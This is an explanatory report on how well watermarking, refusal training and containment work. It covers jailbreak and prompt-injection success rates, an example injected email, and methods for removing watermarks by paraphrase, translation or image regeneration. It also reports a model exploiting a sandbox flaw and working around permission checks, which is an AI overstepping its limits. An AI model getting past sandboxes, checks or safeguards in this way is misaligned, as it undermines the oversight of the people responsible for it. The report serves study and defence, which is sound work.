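# How well technical safeguards for AI work: watermarking, refusal training and containment

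## What are the three safeguards, and what would it mean for them to work?

Technical safeguards for artificial intelligence are measures built into an AI system, or placed around it, to prevent or limit harm. Developers rely especially on watermarking, refusal training and containment. The two broad forms of harm are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write a convincing scam. Loss of control is when the system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

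Watermarking acts on the output of an AI system. The system places a hidden pattern in the text, picture or recording it generates, and a matching detector can find that pattern later. The pattern can lie in word choices, pixels or a sound wave, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers. If someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded high street and posts it as news, a picture editor can run the file through the detector and learn that a machine made it. The watermark does not stop anyone from making or posting the picture, and it helps only people who check for it.

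Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For example, if a man asks a chatbot for software that would secretly copy his partner's messages, the chatbot should refuse. The model may well still have the knowledge needed to help him, since the training changes its responses but doesn't necessarily remove that knowledge. Many companies also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. An input that gets past the training or the classifiers is called a jailbreak.

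Containment limits what an AI system can affect, whatever the system tries to do. This matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or using websites over many steps. A programmer might let a coding agent work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the project and no internet connection. If the agent deletes every file, the programmer loses only the copy. The sandbox doesn't control what the programmer later does with the agent's code, which is one reason developers use several safeguards together.

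### How a language model writes, and who holds it

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word. After "the cat sat on the", it might give 40% to "mat", 15% to "floor" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The software usually picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the choice is random, a model may decline a request once and answer the same request the next time.

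The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, set during training and used to calculate those probabilities from the text so far. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users send requests over the internet. The company can therefore put filters around the model, decide who gets which version, and fix problems after release. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI committed to reproducing each reported jailbreak of its GPT-5.6 models, fixing the gap and testing again.

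An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer gives up all of those controls. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which draws on the institute's own tests of AI systems, notes that users can switch off the surrounding filters and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. It also notes that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts.

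### Whom a safeguard must withstand

The mildest opponent is a careless user who isn't trying to defeat the safeguard. This user might crop and compress a picture before sending it on, or tell an agent to tidy a folder without saying which files matter. These actions are so common that a safeguard that can't handle them will fail constantly.

A casual attacker wants to get past the safeguard but will spend little time or money and mostly reuses other people's tricks. Some safeguards fail even against this kind of attacker. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For the weakest model, Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost an estimated $58. Some of the working jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in public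 forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

A skilled and patient attacker studies the particular safeguard, learns from each failure and invents new methods. For some of the models FAR.AI tested, this expertise increased the number of jailbreaks about tenfold. How much the attacker can see also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an attacker who holds the weights and can inspect every internal calculation, one who sees only the probabilities for each next word, and one who sees only the finished text. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot usually sees only the finished text, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the fullest access.

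The attacker may be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, to make it act against its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant to forward a month of internal messages. One such email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every susceptible assistant that summarises it.

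Finally, the opponent may be the AI system itself. During outside testing before release, the same Anthropic model exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Monitoring of the company's internal use also caught the model working around classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That is reassuring, but a sandbox has to contain the model whatever its motive.

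Calling a safeguard "effective" is meaningless without saying which opponent it is effective against. The prompt-injection results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the same document show how much effectiveness can vary with the opponent, even for the same model.

| Opponent | Share of attempts that succeeded | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of known attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 tries |
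| Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios, 200 tries each |
| Stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios, 200 tries each |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the fixed collection covers several kinds of task, while the other two tests cover only coding. On coding alone, the fixed attacks did even worse, with 0.3% succeeding within 15 tries. In the two coding tests, a cybersecurity classifier diverted many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. A user would still have suffered the consequences of those attacks.

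### Measures

Judging a tool that sorts items into harmful and harmless, or machine-made and human-made, requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful or machine-made items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or human-made items that it flags. Either rate is easy to perfect alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

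A detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are machine-made, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the machine-made pictures and 99 of the other 9,900, so slightly more than half of the pictures it flags are not machine-made.

Refusal training also needs two measurements, one of how often the model refuses malicious requests and one of how often it helps with permitted ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent, 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Published figures often don't include both measurements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the company released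 an earlier model, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it gives only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack works, or the share of targets successfully attacked within a set number of attempts. It also depends on how success is defined, since a looser rule would give a higher rate from the same transcripts. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tried automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judging models agreed.

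Whether a rate refers to attempts or to targets makes a great difference, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that stops 93 attacks in 100 gives each try a 7% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. With fifty tries it is 97%. The ten-try figure is close to what Bengio and colleagues reported for the leading models of 2025. In tests, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time.

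Real tries are seldom independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. With additional prompt-injection detectors switched on, 2.05% of the first automated attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, the formula would predict at least one success within 200 tries in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Only 18 had one, because the successes were concentrated in those scenarios and the other 22 had none. If an attacker learns from each failure, later tries are more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula gives too low a figure when it uses the first-try rate.

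Another measure is expert time, which is how long skilled testers need to defeat the safeguard. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Testers defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly available method. The later system took them more than 7 hours, and they had to develop a new method.

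This is real progress, but Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, called expert time a "pretty rough metric". He reported that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, so a time means little unless the subject is given. Expert time also measures only the first break. Once a method is public, the next person needs only the time it takes to find and copy it. FAR.AI applies the same idea to money. It estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found no such jailbreak for the two strongest models, and put the likely cost above $14,000.

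### Three questions that are often confused

Asking whether a safeguard works can mean three things: does it work in a test, does it hold against an attacker who adapts to it, and does it reduce harm in the world? People often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

The usual test runs a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat but is a poor guide to what a determined opponent can do. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences try to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted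 material. Attack success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with tuned ones. The researchers allowed themselves ample computing power, so their result establishes that the defences can be broken, but not how much computing power an attacker would need.

Later work found the same gap, though it was not always as wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that did well on 420 fixed cases let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

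Adaptive attackers sometimes fail. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking against an attacking program that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Guarding a known secret is a narrow task, though, and specifying in advance every form that dangerous advice might take is much harder.

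Test results are even less direct evidence of real-world harm, which they can overstate or understate. A jailbroken answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice, so the UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk. Test attackers also have advantages that real ones typically lack. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and is more likely to be noticed with each attempt. A safeguard that looks weak in a stress test may therefore still prevent a good deal of harm.

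Even a perfect refusal prevents nothing if the person gets the same help elsewhere. FAR.AI expects refused attackers to try several models, so it argues that the safety of the whole field depends greatly on the capable model with the weakest safeguards within reach. A company can count the requests it blocked, but it usually cannot see what the users did next. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers build and release models so quickly that there is little chance to study safeguards under realistic conditions.

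Safeguards may also reduce harm by delaying it. The UK AI Security Institute does not expect them to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly and someone will eventually release one without protection. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common, giving defenders time to prepare. By that standard, a safeguard that attackers will eventually defeat can be worth having if defenders use that time.

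## How is a watermark hidden in text, images and sound, and how is it read back?

Software can hide a watermark in a text's choice of words. Language models often choose between words that would suit the reader equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" for the sky, and normally a random number settles the choice. If a secret rule settles it instead, anyone who has the rule can later check whether a passage follows it more closely than would be likely by chance. Software can also mark text after it is written, by swapping synonyms or inserting unusual characters, but *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can leave noticeable traces.

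### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that later researchers use as a baseline. For each new word, the software takes four steps:

1. It puts the previous word through a hash function, a calculation that gives a random-looking number but always the same number for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, is often one half.
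3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green word.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word at random, as usual.

The lists change with the previous word, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "was". A reader sees no pattern.

In the simplest version, the software bans red words. This makes the watermark very easy to detect but can ruin the text. If "Obama" happens to be red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. Adding δ to the green scores instead largely avoids the problem, because it has a strong effect when several words are suitable but almost none when only one is. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of each green word against each red one by about 7.4. If four words are equally likely and two are green, the chance of picking a green word rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% and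 the word is red, its probability falls only to about 99.3%, even if every alternative is green.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It works through the passage, recomputes the green list for each word from the word before it, and counts the green words. Someone writing without the rule should use green words at about the rate γ, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

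z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green words and T is the total number of words. The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose 140 words in a 200-word passage are green and γ = 0.5. The number expected by chance is 100, so 40 are extra. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, which gives z ≈ 5.7.

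Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, which unwatermarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. They tested it on 500 watermarked continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The passages had about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the passages. Those it missed were mostly ones in which the model had few real choices, often because it was reproducing human-written text it had memorised. The detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the most varied choices.

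The figure of 3 in 100,000 assumes that each word has an independent chance of being green, which isn't true when phrases repeat. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the full name fifty times gets fifty green words from one coincidence. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues count each repeated pair only once. Even so, the formula may be too optimistic, since *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that z-score detection produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts.

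### Changing only the source of the randomness

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a method that doesn't change them. The model computes its probabilities as usual, but the software picks each token using numbers calculated from a secret key and the previous few tokens, instead of a random number. These numbers look random to anyone without the key.

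The software gives each possible next word a keyed number u between 0 and 1, and picks the word with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that word. If the words are equally likely, this is the word with the highest u. Suppose that after "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" has p = 0.40 and u = 0.5, while "floor" has p = 0.15 and u = 0.9. Their values are about 0.18 and 0.50, so the software picks "floor" over "mat". Over many different keyed numbers, it would still pick "mat" 40% of the time and "floor" 15%, the same as without a watermark.

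The winning words tend to have high keyed numbers, though, and the detector checks for this by recalculating u for every word in a passage, using only the key and the text. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unwatermarked text and lean towards 1 in watermarked text. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype built at OpenAI, where he was working.

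The method replaces the randomness in a model's choice of words, so it needs a model that chooses with some randomness. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson specifies a model running at a "nonzero temperature". Temperature controls how much chance enters into each choice, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. The method also makes answers less varied. With the same key, context and probabilities, it always picks the same word, so a person who asks a question twice is more likely to get the same answer.

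Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, keeps some real chance in the process by holding a small tournament for each word:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed.
2. From the seed it gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities. A three-round tournament has eight candidates, and a likely word may appear several times.
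4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, with a coin toss to settle ties, until one word is left.

The experiments generally used 30 rounds. That would require more than a billion candidates if the software drew them all, but it can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly. When each match has two competitors, no word gains an advantage on average over all possible seeds, because the scores have nothing to do with the words' meanings. Larger matches give a stronger watermark but distort the model's choices.

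The simplest detector reads the watermark back by averaging the scores of the chosen words over all the rounds. Ordinary text should average 0.5, and watermarked text only slightly more. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) reports a test in which correctly flagged texts averaged 0.548, against a threshold of 0.515. Such a small difference is detectable because even a 200-token passage has 6,000 scores when there are 30 rounds.

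Google tested whether watermarking text affected the quality of responses from its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

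This is strong evidence that users don't notice the watermark. Thumbs ratings wouldn't reflect an error that no user spotted, but standard tests of ability showed no loss either. Dathathri and colleagues did find a small loss of variety, with repeated answers to one question becoming somewhat more alike, though SynthID-Text balanced variety and detection better than Aaronson's method. The watermark adds negligible time. On one small model, the 30-round tournament slowed writing by 0.57%.

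How often the detector finds the watermark depends heavily on the test. Omidi and colleagues ran their own tests and quoted results from Google's.

| Watermark and text | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 50 tokens (Google's test) | 1% | about 30% at best |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens (Google's test) | 1% | 85% |
| SynthID-Text, 100 tokens (Omidi and colleagues' test) | 1% | up to 88% |
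| Green list, 200 tokens (Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test) | 0.003%, in theory | 98.4% |

Surprisingly, the detection rate was slightly higher at 100 tokens than at 400, most likely because of temperature. Omidi and colleagues set it to 1.0 and Google set it to 0.7, so each word choice was more random in the shorter texts. A detection rate therefore means little without the temperature, the text length and the false-positive rate.

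The green list appears to do best, but it had the advantages of distorting the model's word choices and running on a small, older model whose choices were probably less predictable than those of newer models. Dathathri and colleagues compared the green list with a distorting version of SynthID-Text at the same loss of quality and found that SynthID-Text had the higher detection rate.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for some uses. *TextSeal* (2026) warns that in legal or regulatory use a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, so it replaces one of SynthID-Text's usual detectors with a test designed to strictly control the false-positive rate. A stricter threshold misses more watermarked text. A detector can also keep errors low by giving no verdict on doubtful passages.

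### Short, factual and exact text

A watermark is harder to detect in a short passage because evidence accumulates slowly. In the worked example, 70% of the words were green. If that share and γ stay the same, z equals 0.4 × √T, so a passage must be four times as long to double its score. The score is about 5.7 at 200 words, 4 at 100 words and 2.8 at 50 words, which is below the threshold. Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than 50 words.

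Detection also depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next words. Factual statements often have low entropy. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words that could carry the watermark. Code usually has a weaker watermark than prose for a similar reason, because a different symbol might break the program. Comments explaining the code leave more freedom in wording.

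When a text has only one sensible continuation, people and models will write the same thing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code that adds up a list of numbers. Even with a perfect record of the model's choices, no one could tell whether a person or a model wrote such a line.

A watermark is also hard to detect when a model has only lightly edited a text. If a student asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words remain the student's, and the few corrections may not be enough to reveal a watermark. A translation gives a detector more to work with, because Claude chooses every word.

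Progress in AI may weaken text watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Detection rates published for small models may therefore be higher than those achievable with the best current models.

### The Claude watermark

In August 2026, as it prepared to comply with European Union law, Anthropic explained that it would watermark text from its Claude models using a version of SynthID-Text. A secret key and a few preceding words determine the otherwise random choice of the next word. Anthropic compares this with a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random point, instead of rolling a die. The players still cannot predict the moves, but someone who knew pi could tell from a record of the game that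 the moves came from its digits.

A positive result means Claude was probably involved. It doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, or identify the user. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the passage might be too short, or another company's model might have written it, and Anthropic's key can't detect other companies' watermarks.

By December 2026 the watermark covered older models as well as new ones, according to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six of the older models, text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, but these settings control how much randomness there is for the watermark to replace.

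Neither account gives a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a minimum length, so outsiders can't judge how reliable a positive result is on, say, a 150-word email. The published figures for SynthID-Text aren't a substitute, because they come from much smaller models and Anthropic doesn't specify how its version differs from Google's. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing, but it gives no figures and otherwise relies on Google's experiments.

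### Images, video and sound

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, and software can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing.

Some methods add the watermark while the image is being generated. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the software can arrange the starting noise in a secret pattern. The detector then runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise. Other methods alter the finished picture.

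Google chose to add the mark after an image is generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had marked more than ten billion images and video frames across the company's services. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID for its images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that detects it. During training, the encoder marks an image, the software changes the image in an everyday way, such as cropping or compressing it, and the decoder classifies the result as marked or unmarked. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while limiting how visibly the marked image differs from the original.

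Built-in marks can in theory leave image quality unchanged, while marks added afterwards always alter the picture. But a built-in mark depends on a particular generator, so a company with many models and versions might need many detectors. Reading the mark by running the generation process backwards also takes a lot of computation, and Google expects to check images far more often than it creates them. Built-in marks may also make a generator's pictures less varied, which is hard to test. A mark added afterwards works with any generator, and testers can judge its effect by comparing the same picture with and without it.

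Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping the mark invisible, making it carry a long message, and making it survive changes to the image. A stronger mark survives more changes but is easier to see. A longer message gives the decoder more bits (0s and 1s) to read correctly. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits, which can record details such as the model or customer that produced the image. If the decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get the whole message right only about a quarter of the time (0.99^136 ≈ 0.25). Repeating parts of the message would help, but would leave fewer bits for new information.

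To measure how visible watermarks are, Google showed people either a marked or an unmarked image and asked them to look for flaws, collecting 10,000 ratings for each watermarking scheme. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. StegaStamp, an older scheme that was very resistant to noise and loss of image quality, added the most. Google was comparing its own product with rivals, so independent tests would be useful. Logos, pixel art and almost uniform pictures are especially hard to mark invisibly because, like factual sentences, they offer few places to hide a change. Google can choose to leave some of them unmarked.

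Detection on unaltered images is close to perfect. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, SynthID-O's detector found the mark in all 10,000 marked photographs, and the seven rival schemes or variants each scored at least 99.95%. Unlike with text, the schemes barely differ in detecting an unaltered mark, so how well the mark survives changes to the image matters much more in comparing them.

The image detector also sets its threshold differently from the green-list detector. Gowal and colleagues compare a new image's score with the scores of images they know to be unmarked, rather than assuming that unmarked images' scores follow a formula. If 9 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new image, the estimated probability that an unmarked image would score that high is (1 + 9)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.1%. This estimate is reliable only if the new image resembles those in the comparison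 set.

Software can mark video in much the same way, frame by frame. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced SynthID's extension to video. The software can mark one part of a video or sound clip while the model generates the next, so the user waits less.

For speech, Meta's open-source AudioSeal adds a faint signal to a finished recording. A loud sound can hide a quieter one close to it in time and pitch, so AudioSeal is trained to take advantage of this, and the signal can be stronger where the speech would mask it. The detector gives a separate result for each of the thousands of samples in a second of sound, so it can pick out a few seconds of generated speech in an otherwise genuine recording. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 models or versions.

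### Metadata, records and guesses from style

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it, and Claude attaches such a record to supported image files.

The software that makes the file writes the record, calculates a hash of the file's contents and signs both with a private key. A checking program uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, then recalculates the hash to see whether anyone has changed the contents since. This check needs no statistical threshold, and the record can hold much more detail than a watermark. A valid signature shows that the signer vouched for the record, but it doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. The record is also stored separately from the pixels, so a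 screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is in the pixels themselves, which is why Google expects companies to use both.

A company could instead keep a copy of everything its model produces and search the collection later. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but saw two problems. Confirming that a passage is in the collection could reveal how somebody else used the model. The collection would also contain text that anyone might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

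A company can store fingerprints of images, which are short numerical summaries, and check whether a new image closely matches one. Fingerprints still match after small changes to the image, but Gowal and colleagues found that false matches become more common as the collection grows, so the company may have to delete old entries. They suggest using watermarks and fingerprints together, since an image that has the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint is harder to fake.

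Detectors such as Pangram classify text by its style, without a secret key or stored copy. According to Anthropic, they look for habits such as a fondness for the word "quietly". They can be used on text from any model, including one whose developer adds no watermark. But their results are guesses based on resemblance, and a person may happen to write like a machine. Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. There may also be fewer clues to detect as models' writing becomes more like people's.

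## Can watermarks be removed or forged?

A watermark can fail through accidental damage, deliberate removal or forgery, and each harms different people. Compressing, cropping or screenshotting a picture can accidentally damage its mark, as can copy-editing a paragraph of marked text. This harms whoever checks the file later, such as a picture editor who finds no mark and wrongly takes the image for a photograph. Someone can also deliberately alter machine-made material to remove the mark and pass it off as human work, which harms the people it deceives.

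Forging a watermark means putting a company's mark on material that its system never made. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *MetaSeal* that this could harm the reputations of AI developers and the rights of artists. A forged mark could also discredit a genuine photograph of a crime, because a detector would identify it as AI-generated. A strict detection threshold protects against accidental matches but not deliberate forgery.

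### Text

The earlier example of a green-list watermark had 140 green words in a 200-word passage, 40 more than expected by chance, for a score of z ≈ 5.7. If someone replaces half the words without knowing which are green, about 70 of the 100 remaining words will be green, and so will about 50 of the 100 new ones, by chance. The total falls to about 120, which lowers z to (120 − 100)/7.07, or about 2.8, well below the threshold of 4.

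This calculation is accurate only if the replaced words form one block. Each green list depends on the previous word, so replacing one word also randomizes whether the next word is green. If the replacements are scattered at random, only a quarter of the words survive along with the word before them. The green-word count is then about 110 and z is about 1.4. SynthID-Text uses the previous four tokens, so a token still carries evidence of the watermark only if it and the four before it all survive. With half the tokens replaced at random, that is true of about one token in 32.

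Light copy-editing weakens the watermark much less. If an editor changes one word in ten, 81% of the pairs remain unchanged and z is still about 4.6.

A designer could make the pattern depend on fewer neighbouring words, or on none, but Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) point out in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* that this makes the pattern easier for outsiders to work out. If the same words are always green, anyone who collects enough marked text can identify them because they appear too often.

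Mixing in human text also weakens the evidence. Suppose a student puts the marked 200-word passage in an essay and writes the other 800 words. About 540 of the 1,000 words would be green, when 500 would be expected by chance. The excess is still 40, but chance variation is larger over 1,000 words, so z is only about 2.5. A detector could find the marked passage by checking each 200-word stretch separately, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold would need to be stricter.

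Schäfer and colleagues measured how rewriting affects watermark detection in 200-token passages from a small language model. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, paraphrased or translated each passage. The table gives the share of watermarked passages that each detector flagged, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unwatermarked English text.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
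|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

Translation replaces every word, so it removes almost all trace of the green-list and SynthID-Text watermarks. ATW bases its pattern on the meaning of the preceding text, which helps against paraphrase but not translation. DEW, the researchers' own scheme, also gives words with similar meanings similar scores, so a translated word often still carries some evidence of the watermark. This lowers the quality of the text. When GPT-4o-mini compared marked and unmarked passages, it chose the unmarked one more often, by 11 percentage points for DEW and almost nothing for SynthID-Text.

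The thresholds were set using unaltered English text, so the true false-positive rates for paraphrased or translated text may differ from 1%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by also paraphrasing unwatermarked text. It tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. After paraphrasing, the detector found the watermark in 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of the unwatermarked paraphrases.

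Removing a watermark is useful to an attacker only if the text is still good. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the mark was gone and the text passed an automated quality check. By this measure, the attack that removed the most marks did worse than the much simpler method of having another language model rewrite the text. Rewriting doesn't require a secret key, access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme, so a casual attacker can do it as well as an expert.

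### Images

At NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, organisers held a public contest called "Erasing the Invisible", in which entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks from images while preserving image quality. In one track they knew the watermarking scheme but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the organisers measured removal by the share of images still flagged as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

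The watermarks did badly. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth of 65 removed them from all 150 of its test images, with a loss of quality the team considered minimal. But entrants had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could submit images for scoring up to five times a day in each track and learn from the results.

A much broader test followed in September 2026. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, ran 34 attacks against 32 schemes, of which 26 add the mark to a finished picture and six build it in during generation. The attacks fell into four classes:

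- ordinary distortions, such as compression, cropping, blur and rotation;
- regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture;
- purification, which smooths out small disturbances in the pixels;
- attacks designed specifically to erase watermarks.

Many of the newer schemes survived moderate compression, blur, changes in brightness and small crops, which are the changes that happen when people share pictures without trying to remove the watermark. Rotation was the main exception. Turning a picture by 30 degrees defeated many otherwise sturdy marks because the detector could no longer locate them. Schemes that include a pattern for realigning the picture worked better.

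Watermarks also survived attacks better in larger images. Across 24 schemes that add the mark after the image is made, the average detection rate under attack rose from 59% for images of 299 by 299 pixels to 73% for images of 2040 by 1300. Detectors usually shrink a large image before reading it, which averages out much of the damage. These rates were measured at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and some schemes are very sensitive to that choice. HiDDeN, an older scheme with a 30-bit message, detected 82% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 1% at a rate of one in a hundred million.

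Regeneration damaged watermarks the most. On the smallest pictures, it made detectors misread an average of 37% of the message bits, compared with 17% for purification and the 50% expected from guessing. On the largest pictures, regeneration still caused 31% of bits to be misread, while purification lost about half its effect. Regeneration redraws the picture with new pixels throughout, so little is left of a watermark added after the picture was made.

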